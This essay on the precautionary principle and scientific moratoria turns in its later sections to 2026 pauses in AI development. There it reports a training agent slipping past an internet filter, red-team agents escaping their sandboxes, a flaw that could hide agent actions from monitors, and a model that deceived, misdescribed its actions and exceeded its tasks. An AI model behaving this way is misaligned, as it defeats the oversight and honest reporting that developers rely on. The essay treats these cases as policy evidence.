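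Drug approval follows the precautionary principle. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, most of them in countries that had allowed it and very few in the United States.

A regulator who follows the worst-case version of the principle chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin, and it can be excessively cautious. If one option yields a benefit of either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, a regulator using maximin chooses the first, because 6 is better than 5, even if the second is 99 percent certain to yield 15.

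Another rule, minimax regret, tells people to choose the option that could leave them least far behind the best they might have done. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson compared the two rules with the example of a dying lake. Scientists might be able to save it by adding an iron compound, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm from the iron as −5, the possible results are:

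| | Only iron can save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | Nothing can save the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favors doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. Minimax regret favors adding iron, because that choice could turn out at most 5 points worse than the alternative, while doing nothing could turn out 7 points worse. Both rules sound cautious, so advice to be cautious doesn't settle which option to choose.

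### Why the strong version forbids everything

Sunstein objects to a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulators to act against any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Critics usually complain that this would be too expensive. Sunstein argues that it would also be useless, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some plausible risk, and a regulator who followed the rule consistently would have to reject them all.

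If a regulator approves a new drug quickly, it may injure people, but if she insists on years of tests, patients whom the drug would have saved will die. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate.

In 2001 the US government was deciding whether to lower the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Each year, the stricter limit would have cost more than $200 million and prevented between 5 and 112 deaths. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers then dug private wells with even worse water.

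Sunstein also explains that the principle still seems to offer clear guidance because people tend to notice only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, assume that nature is mostly harmless, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. For example, they may pay more attention to a new drug's side effects, which are in the news, than to the disease it treats, which has been killing people for centuries.

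This is a convincing case against any rule that a merely plausible risk can trigger. But it does not show that the risks on each side are equal. A regulator can still ask which is larger, more likely or harder to reverse. If she does, she is doing something close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and supporters of the precautionary principle have to explain what the principle adds.

The dilemma objection, as the philosopher Daniel Steel calls it in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, is that the principle is true but trivial on a weak reading and contradicts itself on a strong one. Several writers have looked for a version in between.

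### Narrower versions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) would keep the worst-case rule but use it only in suitable cases. He borrowed his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, and a fuller version followed in 2006:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
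- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- Those outcomes are realistic possibilities.

Buying insurance is an everyday example. A homeowner gives up a premium she will hardly miss, and in return a fire can't ruin her.

Gardiner argues that climate change plausibly meets the conditions too. He cites an estimate that stabilizing emissions would cost about 2 percent of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling calculated that, with a permanent loss of that size, Americans would reach twice their current income in 2062 instead of 2060. Two years is a short delay if accepting it helps to avoid a catastrophe.

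The conditions largely answer the charge that the rule forbids everything, because they seldom hold on both sides of a decision. Patients care a lot about what a new drug could do for them, so the rule doesn't apply to most drugs. Steel replies that the conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and costs almost nothing, nearly any sensible rule will recommend it, whereas real policies usually involve hard trade-offs. That is a little unfair, since 2 percent of world production is a lot of money. But he is right that the rule offers no guidance once people do care about what they would give up. *There is no core to precaution*, another reply, argues that no single formula can capture the variety of precautionary practices.

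Steel proposes a requirement of proportionality, which has two parts. The first, consistency, rules out a precaution if the version of the principle that justifies it would also forbid it. Suppose the version is "act whenever there is some scientific evidence that people's water may poison them." This would justify a strict arsenic limit, but it would also forbid the limit if it drove people to dirtier wells. A strict limit combined with subsidies for small water companies could pass. The second, efficiency, requires choosing the cheapest precaution that passes the consistency test.

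People can also adjust how much evidence of harm they require before taking a precaution. If a mere possibility is enough, almost every precaution will fail the consistency test, so they have to require more, but not so much that uncertainty leads to endless delay. This approach is more flexible than the Rawlsian conditions but leaves more to judgment, so two reasonable people could require different amounts of evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

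*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and four co-authors, limits the principle to harms that could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin. It argues that even a small risk of ruin becomes almost certain ruin if taken enough times. Suppose a gambler can stake everything she owns on a bet with a 99 percent chance of increasing her money by half and a 1 percent chance of leaving her with nothing. On average, each bet multiplies her money by 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.485, so she should keep playing if only the average matters. But after 500 bets, her chance of having any money left is 0.99^500, or less than 1 percent. The average is high only because she would have an enormous sum in the rare case that she never loses.

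Taleb and his co-authors applied this reasoning to genetically modified crops, which can spread around the world. They did not apply it to individual nuclear plants, because they expected the damage from an accident to stay local. Many people who accept the reasoning would not apply it to modified crops, because they see no realistic way for one to ruin the planet.

The arithmetic also assumes that the danger does not keep shrinking. If the gambler's chance of ruin started at 1 percent and halved with every bet, she would have about a 98 percent chance of never going broke, however long she played. People who repeatedly risk ruin therefore need to make each step much safer than the last, even if every step looks worthwhile on its own.

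### The case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended a norm nearly opposite to the precautionary principle in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He thought people become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. If people had to know how an action would turn out before taking it, they could never act, and existing dangers would go on killing people. The history of anesthesia supports his view, since it became far safer over decades of daily use.

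Wildavsky also pointed out that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where people may be less used to dealing with it. Conko (2011), writing for an advocacy group that opposes much regulation, makes a similar argument in *Reject the Precautionary Principle a Threat to Technological Progress*. Medicines, airbags and pesticides all have dangers but make people safer or better fed overall.

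Other writers turned this into rules. Max More, a philosopher who promotes the use of technology to improve the human condition, published the proactionary principle in 2004. It requires anyone who wants to restrict a technology to rely on science instead of popular fears, count the benefits that people would lose, and keep the restriction proportionate. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that governments should allow new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. Both men put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology.

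Delay can cause deaths. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and burned more fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose, so people heated their homes less. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities by 2014, far more than the radiation is known to have caused. Such deaths are easy to overlook. Patients who die while regulators study a drug seldom learn that it would have saved them, so officials usually get less blame for delaying a good drug than for approving a bad one.

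The case for trial and error is weaker when mistakes are slow to appear, or when nobody can correct them. A rule that allows a product until someone proves serious harm also favors whoever controls the evidence. Governments allowed leaded gasoline more or less by default, while the industry funded much of the research on its dangers.

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, only a few filling stations sold leaded gasoline in 1923, but by the 1970s refineries and carmakers had built their products around it.

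His answer was to prefer technologies that people can easily correct, and to watch for mistakes early. This keeps much of what Wildavsky valued, because people can still experiment, but they have to give up or postpone some experiments that they could not reverse.

### What waiting is worth

Whether it pays to put off an irreversible step depends on what people would learn in the meantime. Suppose a project pays 10 if it succeeds and costs 100 if it causes irreversible harm, and the chance of harm is 5 percent. Going ahead now is worth

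(0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 100) = 4.5.

Suppose waiting a year would reduce the benefit of success from 10 to 9. If the developer learns nothing during the year and then goes ahead, the project is worth (0.95 × 9) − 5 = 3.55, which is less than if she had not waited. If the year's research is certain to reveal any danger, she can cancel a harmful project and lose nothing, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55.

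Most research falls between these extremes. If it detects a fraction *d* of the dangers, waiting is worth 3.55 + 5*d*. She should wait if the research would catch more than 19 percent of the dangers, because waiting is then worth more than 4.5.

The result depends on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Share of dangers the research must detect for waiting to pay |
|---|---|
| None | more than 19% |
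| The research also wrongly stops a tenth of safe projects | more than 36% |
| Waiting costs half the benefit | more than 95% |
| The harm is repairable and costs only 10 | waiting never pays |

If the harm is repairable, going ahead now is worth 9, more than the 8.55 she could get from waiting even if the research were perfect. Wildavsky and Thierer are right about cases like this.

If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, going ahead now is worth −40.5, so the developer shouldn't do it. She also shouldn't go ahead after the year unless the research would have caught more than about 83 percent of the dangers. Otherwise she would do better to keep waiting or drop the project. A delay with a little extra testing therefore isn't enough for a technology whose worst outcome is enormous.

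### Whether AI policy should wait for evidence

In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. He wrote that rules for AI had to rest on "empirical evidence and science." Members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. That year seventeen researchers argued in an article that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" policies only if the evidence of risk meets a high standard.

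Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and can choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and an unprecedented disaster has no past cases to study. Companies that would be affected by new rules also fund much of the research.

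They also compare today's calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence." They point out that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't make the article's argument wrong, and people without such ties have made it too.

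The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' reply is its distinction between two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, let outsiders assess the risks, and report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is also a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, of which the United States had fully adopted only one in February 2025, a government AI institute.

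The break-ins of 2026 support this argument, because the companies largely decided what to reveal about them and when. A law requiring prompt reports would have given them little extra work, since they would mostly have had to write down what had happened. Paperwork can accumulate, and officials may later use the reports to justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that voters in a democracy should not need protection from information that might persuade them.

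Process rules therefore pass nearly every test in this debate, including More's demand for proportionate measures. Substantive rules are harder to settle. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author is seriously worried about extinction from AI, still defends science's slow and conservative standards, because policymakers who could act on speculation might ban vaccines instead of writing careful AI rules. But the post also warns that these standards could get people killed. The first report of the UN's climate panel appeared 94 years after Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896.

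AI changes much faster than the climate does. A METR trial suggested that AI tools from early 2025 slightly slowed programmers down. When researchers tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design failed because participants dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. This is a fast-moving example of Collingridge's dilemma, because people had come to depend on the tools before anyone could finish measuring their effects.

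How long policymakers should wait depends on what they want evidence of. If they insist on evidence that AI has caused mass deaths, they will get it only after people have died, or never if humanity goes extinct. They can reasonably ask for evidence of the steps that would lead to such outcomes. Some of this evidence has appeared since Newsom's veto, in the break-ins of 2026. Persson (2016) suggests in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?* that extra precaution makes sense when acting in time matters at least as much as being right, and loss of control would be such a case.

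AI companies have accepted parts of the burden of proof, as in OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts and Anthropic's report on sabotage. But each company chooses its own standard and decides whether it has met that standard, which drug companies are not allowed to do. If Miles Brundage's criticism of OpenAI's 2025 post was right, the position OpenAI took in it fell short of even the weak version of the precautionary principle.

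### What a delay would cost

People who want to develop AI quickly have a serious argument in the benefits, especially in medicine. About 60 million people die each year. In the best possible case for speed, advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, so a one-year delay would cost about 60 million lives. Human extinction would cost about 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

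60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

If AI would instead prevent 1 percent of deaths, a reduction of 0.0075 percentage points (about 1 in 13,000) would be enough. In either case, a ten-year delay would need a reduction roughly ten times as large. Also counting higher incomes and better health would raise the required reduction, while counting future generations would make it far smaller.

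The two sides disagree partly about how large the risk and the benefits are. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent, safety research that removed a tenth of it would be more than enough to justify a year's delay, even on the most optimistic view of the benefits. If the risk is 0.1 percent, a year's delay could not be worth it on that view, but it could be if AI would prevent only 1 percent of deaths. In both cases, developers would have to use the year to learn something, but they could leave the models that people already use in service.

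Applying the Rawlsian conditions to AI leads to the same disagreement. One condition is that reliable probabilities are unavailable, and nobody has them for an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue against precaution here, even consider estimating them meaningless, which would fully satisfy this condition. Nearly everyone would also find human extinction unacceptable, which meets another condition.

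Whether loss of control is a realistic possibility is more controversial. According to Hopster, a realistic possibility of harm is the one requirement on which all scholars of the principle seem to agree. Uuk and colleagues found loss of control "weakly plausible." The break-ins somewhat strengthen the case that it is realistic, because they happened on real networks, though none of the models is known to have tried to escape human control permanently.

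A permanent ban on advanced AI clearly fails the condition that people care little about the gains, since someone with an incurable disease may care about little else. A delay of a year or two comes closer to meeting it, because most people would still get the benefits later, as with Schelling's doubled income. But some patients would die during the delay, so it meets the condition only if the possible catastrophe is bad enough and likely enough to make those losses small by comparison.

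Steel's consistency test also favors a short delay over a ban. AI might destroy humanity, and without AI humanity might fail to stop a future plague. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to trigger the precautionary principle, it forbids both building AI and banning it. Requiring some scientific evidence gives a clearer answer, because there is now some evidence that AI agents can get past the controls on them, and little evidence that the next year will bring a plague that only a more advanced model could stop.

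The worst-case rule also assumes that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum outcome. A company that delays its own model has no such guarantee if a rival goes ahead with a similar one a few months later.

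## Moratoria in science and pauses in AI development

When one group pauses alone, its rivals can continue. A moratorium is meant to remove that danger by stopping them too. Biologists have tried moratoria several times since 1974, with mixed results. AI companies have never agreed on one, though in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or delayed parts of their own work.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

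In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, to other DNA and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and called Berg to object that if the bacteria escaped from the laboratory, they might spread a cancer virus among people. Berg asked other colleagues, and enough of them shared Pollack's worry that he changed his mind. In 1972 his group joined the DNA in a test tube but did not put it into bacteria.

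The next year Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues found a much easier way to move genes into bacteria, and many biologists wanted to use it. The National Academy of Sciences set up a committee chaired by Berg. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The rest of molecular biology could continue. Cohen and Boyer, who were among the people best able to do these experiments, signed the letter and so agreed to put them off.

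The committee also called for an international meeting early in 1975, so nobody was agreeing to wait indefinitely. AI Impacts reports that biologists kept to the moratorium even though some disagreed with it.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Some wanted to drop the restrictions altogether, including James Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that anyone hurt by an escaped organism could sue them, which made rules look more attractive. The next day most of them voted to let the work resume under containment matched to the estimated danger, but to keep a ban on the most dangerous experiments, such as those with highly pathogenic organisms.

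In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines for the scientists it funded. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff followed good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks where staff showered before leaving. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. For some of the riskier experiments, the guidelines allowed no more than 1 in 100 million to survive there. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, took more than a year to build the first such strain, which depended on nutrients that the human gut does not supply. An escape would do serious harm only if both barriers failed, and they were unlikely to fail for the same reason.

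NIH scientists then tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

In 2007 Berg said that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks," but that they had no data at the time and "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach." In 2015 he said the committee's members had privately expected little or no risk, though nobody could promise there was none. Berg was defending his own decision, and Watson came to regard the episode as a mistake. The rules set research back more than the moratorium did, because they delayed work on tumor viruses for several years. But the moratorium lasted only about seven months, stopped a small part of the field, and gave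 biologists time to design the containment and find out whether they needed it.

A more serious criticism is that scientists kept the decision largely to themselves. The organizers of Asilomar left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. They invited twelve journalists, though AI Impacts suggests they may have done so only because they feared accusations of a cover-up soon after Watergate. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

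In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier classes of recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents, none of them biologists in the field, spent months questioning experts. The board recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra precautions, and the council agreed. The residents ended up close to NIH's position, although scientists often fear that the public will ban what it doesn't understand.

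### Influenza, edited embryos, mirror bacteria and messages to space

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days while governments considered the risks. The pause lasted a year, and work then resumed only in countries that had settled their rules for it.

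The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza or the SARS or MERS coronaviruses more harmful or contagious. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and began reviewing such proposals one by one. In May 2025 a presidential order again halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a new policy, but they missed their 120-day deadline. Such a pause binds recipients of US grants but not laboratories funded from elsewhere.

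Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy this way until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society that it was appropriate. Three years later He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had heard about his plans beforehand, but none made them public. Chinese authorities sent him to prison for three years, and no other researcher has announced such a birth. But by 2025 a few American startups were raising money to work toward heritable editing.

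In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building mirror bacteria. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, while those in a mirror bacterium would be made of their mirror images. Immune systems recognize molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to detect such a bacterium, as might the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Some of the scientists had themselves worked toward creating mirror cells. The group thought success was at least ten years away and asked funders not to support the work unless new evidence showed it to be safe. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, few people defended making a whole organism, but they disagreed about earlier steps. For instance, a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery could help produce long-lasting drugs, but it would also be a step toward mirror bacteria.

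Astronomers and their colleagues never agreed on whether to send messages to extraterrestrials, which some fear could attract a hostile civilization. Supporters reply that such a civilization could probably detect the Earth's radio signals anyway. According to AI Impacts, the science fiction author David Brin and others called for a conference in the mid-2000s, and most of the field ignored them. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a rule that an international body representing humanity should decide whether to send messages. The academy never adopted the rule. In 2015, 28 scientists and business leaders asked for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages, but someone transmitted again in 2017.

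### Why some moratoria hold

| Case | Few laboratories | Shared funder | Visible breaches | Small loss from waiting | Clear condition for ending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Influenza, 2012 | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Held |
| Heritable editing | No | No | Only after a birth | For most families | No | Broken in 2018 |
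| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Partly | Probably | Yes | Partly | Holding so far |
| Messages to space | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | No | Never agreed |

Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since the cases that held had several of them at once. But it is fairly clear how each one helps.

The number of laboratories matters because a single defector can break a moratorium. Suppose each laboratory has a 2 percent chance of breaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With 10 laboratories, the chance that all of them comply that year is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. With 100, it is about 13 percent. Some moratoria would have to cover many parties, since thousands of clinics can work with human embryos and many people could use a powerful transmitter.

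A shared funder can punish a breach of a moratorium without a new law. In the 1970s, NIH could withdraw the grants that most American biologists depended on. He Jiankui, by contrast, had a private fortune from his companies and kept his project away from the usual scrutiny. Scientists who want credit for a discovery also have to publish it, so journals and colleagues usually find out about a breach, though this helps less once an experiment has changed a child's genes.

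Most of these researchers lost little by waiting, provided that their competitors waited too. The flu researchers could still study the virus in other ways, and nobody's career depends on selling mirror bacteria. A pause is also easier to accept when it has a clear end. Berg's committee promised a meeting within months, while the 2015 summit asked for broad agreement in society without saying how to recognize it.

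### Open letters on AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signers wanted developers to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused to pause. The signers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and Elon Musk.

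The six-month pause would have ended in September, but no leading developer stopped. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but the company kept developing GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company in July, and Google released its most capable model in December.

The 2023 letter compares poorly with Berg's. Most of its signers had no power to stop a training run, while Berg's committee included people who would otherwise have done the experiments. Researchers in 1974 could also tell whether a planned experiment fell into one of the two classes covered by the moratorium, but in 2023 there was no agreed way to tell before training whether a model would be more powerful than GPT-4.

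In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement sets conditions for lifting the ban, but developers and their critics would probably argue for years about whether those conditions had been met.

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the leading companies also signed it. Axios calls "pacing" the "more anodyne term" and points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. A promise to slow down is harder to check than a promise to stop, because if a company takes five months to train a model, outsiders can't tell whether it would otherwise have taken four.

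### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the company stopped using frontier models on its research computers for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through a tool. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume.

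On August 7, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical capability threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slow a model's development over cyber risks. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

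The August 18 post also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that its expanded monitoring, which continues after the pause, used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

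Before restarting the large run, OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it did not publish a test that the models had to pass. It restarted the run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its September 1 post *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same post, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

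Anthropic did not publicly join in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough and that it did not need to slow down.

The pause in September was broader. On September 20 an agent in training found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. *Inference* means running a trained model. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack its own systems in search of others. OpenAI ruled out resuming the run in which the incident happened.

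These conditions were better than the ones in August because the company could fail to meet them. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account that the agents got out of their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet by using previously unknown flaws. If OpenAI had only patched the first gap and continued, those routes would still have been open.

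OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and counted the pause as 11 days. That count starts on the day of the incident, but the company decided on the wider pause afterward, so the wider pause was presumably shorter. In a November essay on keeping people in control of AI, OpenAI wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost."

OpenAI alone decided that it had met its conditions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected safeguards on its public products, but they had not verified the repairs. In the 1970s, biologists could not certify their own weakened bacteria, because an NIH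 committee had to approve each strain first.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

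OpenAI called off a product launch but did not pause its research. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI would look for the cause and keep refining the underlying model. The decision still had a commercial downside, because GPT-6.1 Astra was better than the earlier model at finishing complex tasks, which is what customers pay for. OpenAI set no new launch date. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing new models, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced lines.

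### Anthropic's pauses

In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that after its models' break-ins it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its own training. For several weeks, it stopped using some of its higher-risk training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practices tasks and earns rewards. The pause may therefore have been under way while Anthropic was telling the public that it didn't need to slow down.

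By September 1, Anthropic had resumed most of the work with new safeguards. Fortune (2026) describes one of them, a system that scans a model's actions as they happen, blocks anything that looks like an escape attempt, and alerts a human. Anthropic did not give a figure for the cost of the pause.

On November 30 Amodei announced a longer delay, putting off the pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November until January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* explains that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people want. Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to this work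 and was moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic could go on improving and selling its existing models, so the scope of the pause is narrower than the announcement may suggest. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays." Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this as an experiment and, in Amodei's view, a small first step toward a speed limit.

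Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would give up nearly half of it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay in late 2026 would forgo about as much progress as a twelve-week delay in late 2025.

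Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading on November 19, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. They may have risen for other reasons, and shareholders may have thought the delay would cost little. But the rise is some evidence against the assumption that a publicly traded company can't afford to be cautious.

The condition for ending the delay is vague. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, and nobody outside the company can say what would satisfy it. Amodei also rejects stopping or pausing AI development in general, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he did not say what evidence would persuade it.

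OpenAI published its own essay the same day. It proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and safety conditions that developers would have to meet before crossing each new capability threshold. It did not announce a matching delay.

### Whether a moratorium on AI could hold

For now, AI largely meets the condition that few laboratories can do the work. Only a handful of companies have enough specialized chips to train a frontier model, far fewer than the clinics that could edit an embryo. But they include Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are at most 6 to 12 months behind the American leaders. The group will probably grow as chips get cheaper, so a moratorium of a few months would face fewer potential defectors than one of ten years.

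The AI companies have no shared funder. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its stock market debut alone, and no agency could threaten to withhold money on that scale. A government could still do part of what NIH did by making its contracts depend on a developer's compliance, though it would have less influence over a company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

Breaches of an agreed pause would also be hard to detect. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, but its report on the new containment, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, is dated October 23. A rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did could have waited three weeks longer than OpenAI. In its November essay, OpenAI complained that it had to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards."

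This problem looks easier to solve than the lack of a shared funder. Anthropic let METR study its internal data and interview its staff, and it has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's and could report whether a training run had started. OpenAI has also published its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggested using it alongside other tests to set shared thresholds. According to Business Standard, there is still no agreed measure of how capable a system may become before restrictions should apply.

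AI companies would lose far more by waiting than Berg's colleagues did, who risked little more than being second to publish. But OpenAI's "real competitive cost" was that of pausing while rivals continued. In a joint moratorium, no company would lose customers to such a rival, so the main losses would be delayed revenue and delayed benefits for users. Those losses could still be large, which is a reason to keep a moratorium short and to let existing models stay in service.

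The condition for ending a pause in AI development would be hard to write. Asilomar's participants matched containment to the danger instead of waiting for proof of safety, and their rules could be relaxed as experiments showed how weak the bacteria were. AI developers could similarly require stronger isolation for more capable models, and the September pause shows that they can test such isolation. But they have no equivalent of Curtiss's weakened bacteria, because a stolen or escaped model can run on any computers powerful enough to hold it.

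The six-month, field-wide pause that the 2023 signers wanted would go far beyond the two companies' pauses or anything else a developer has done. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days, about a seventh of six months, and neither stopped all training.

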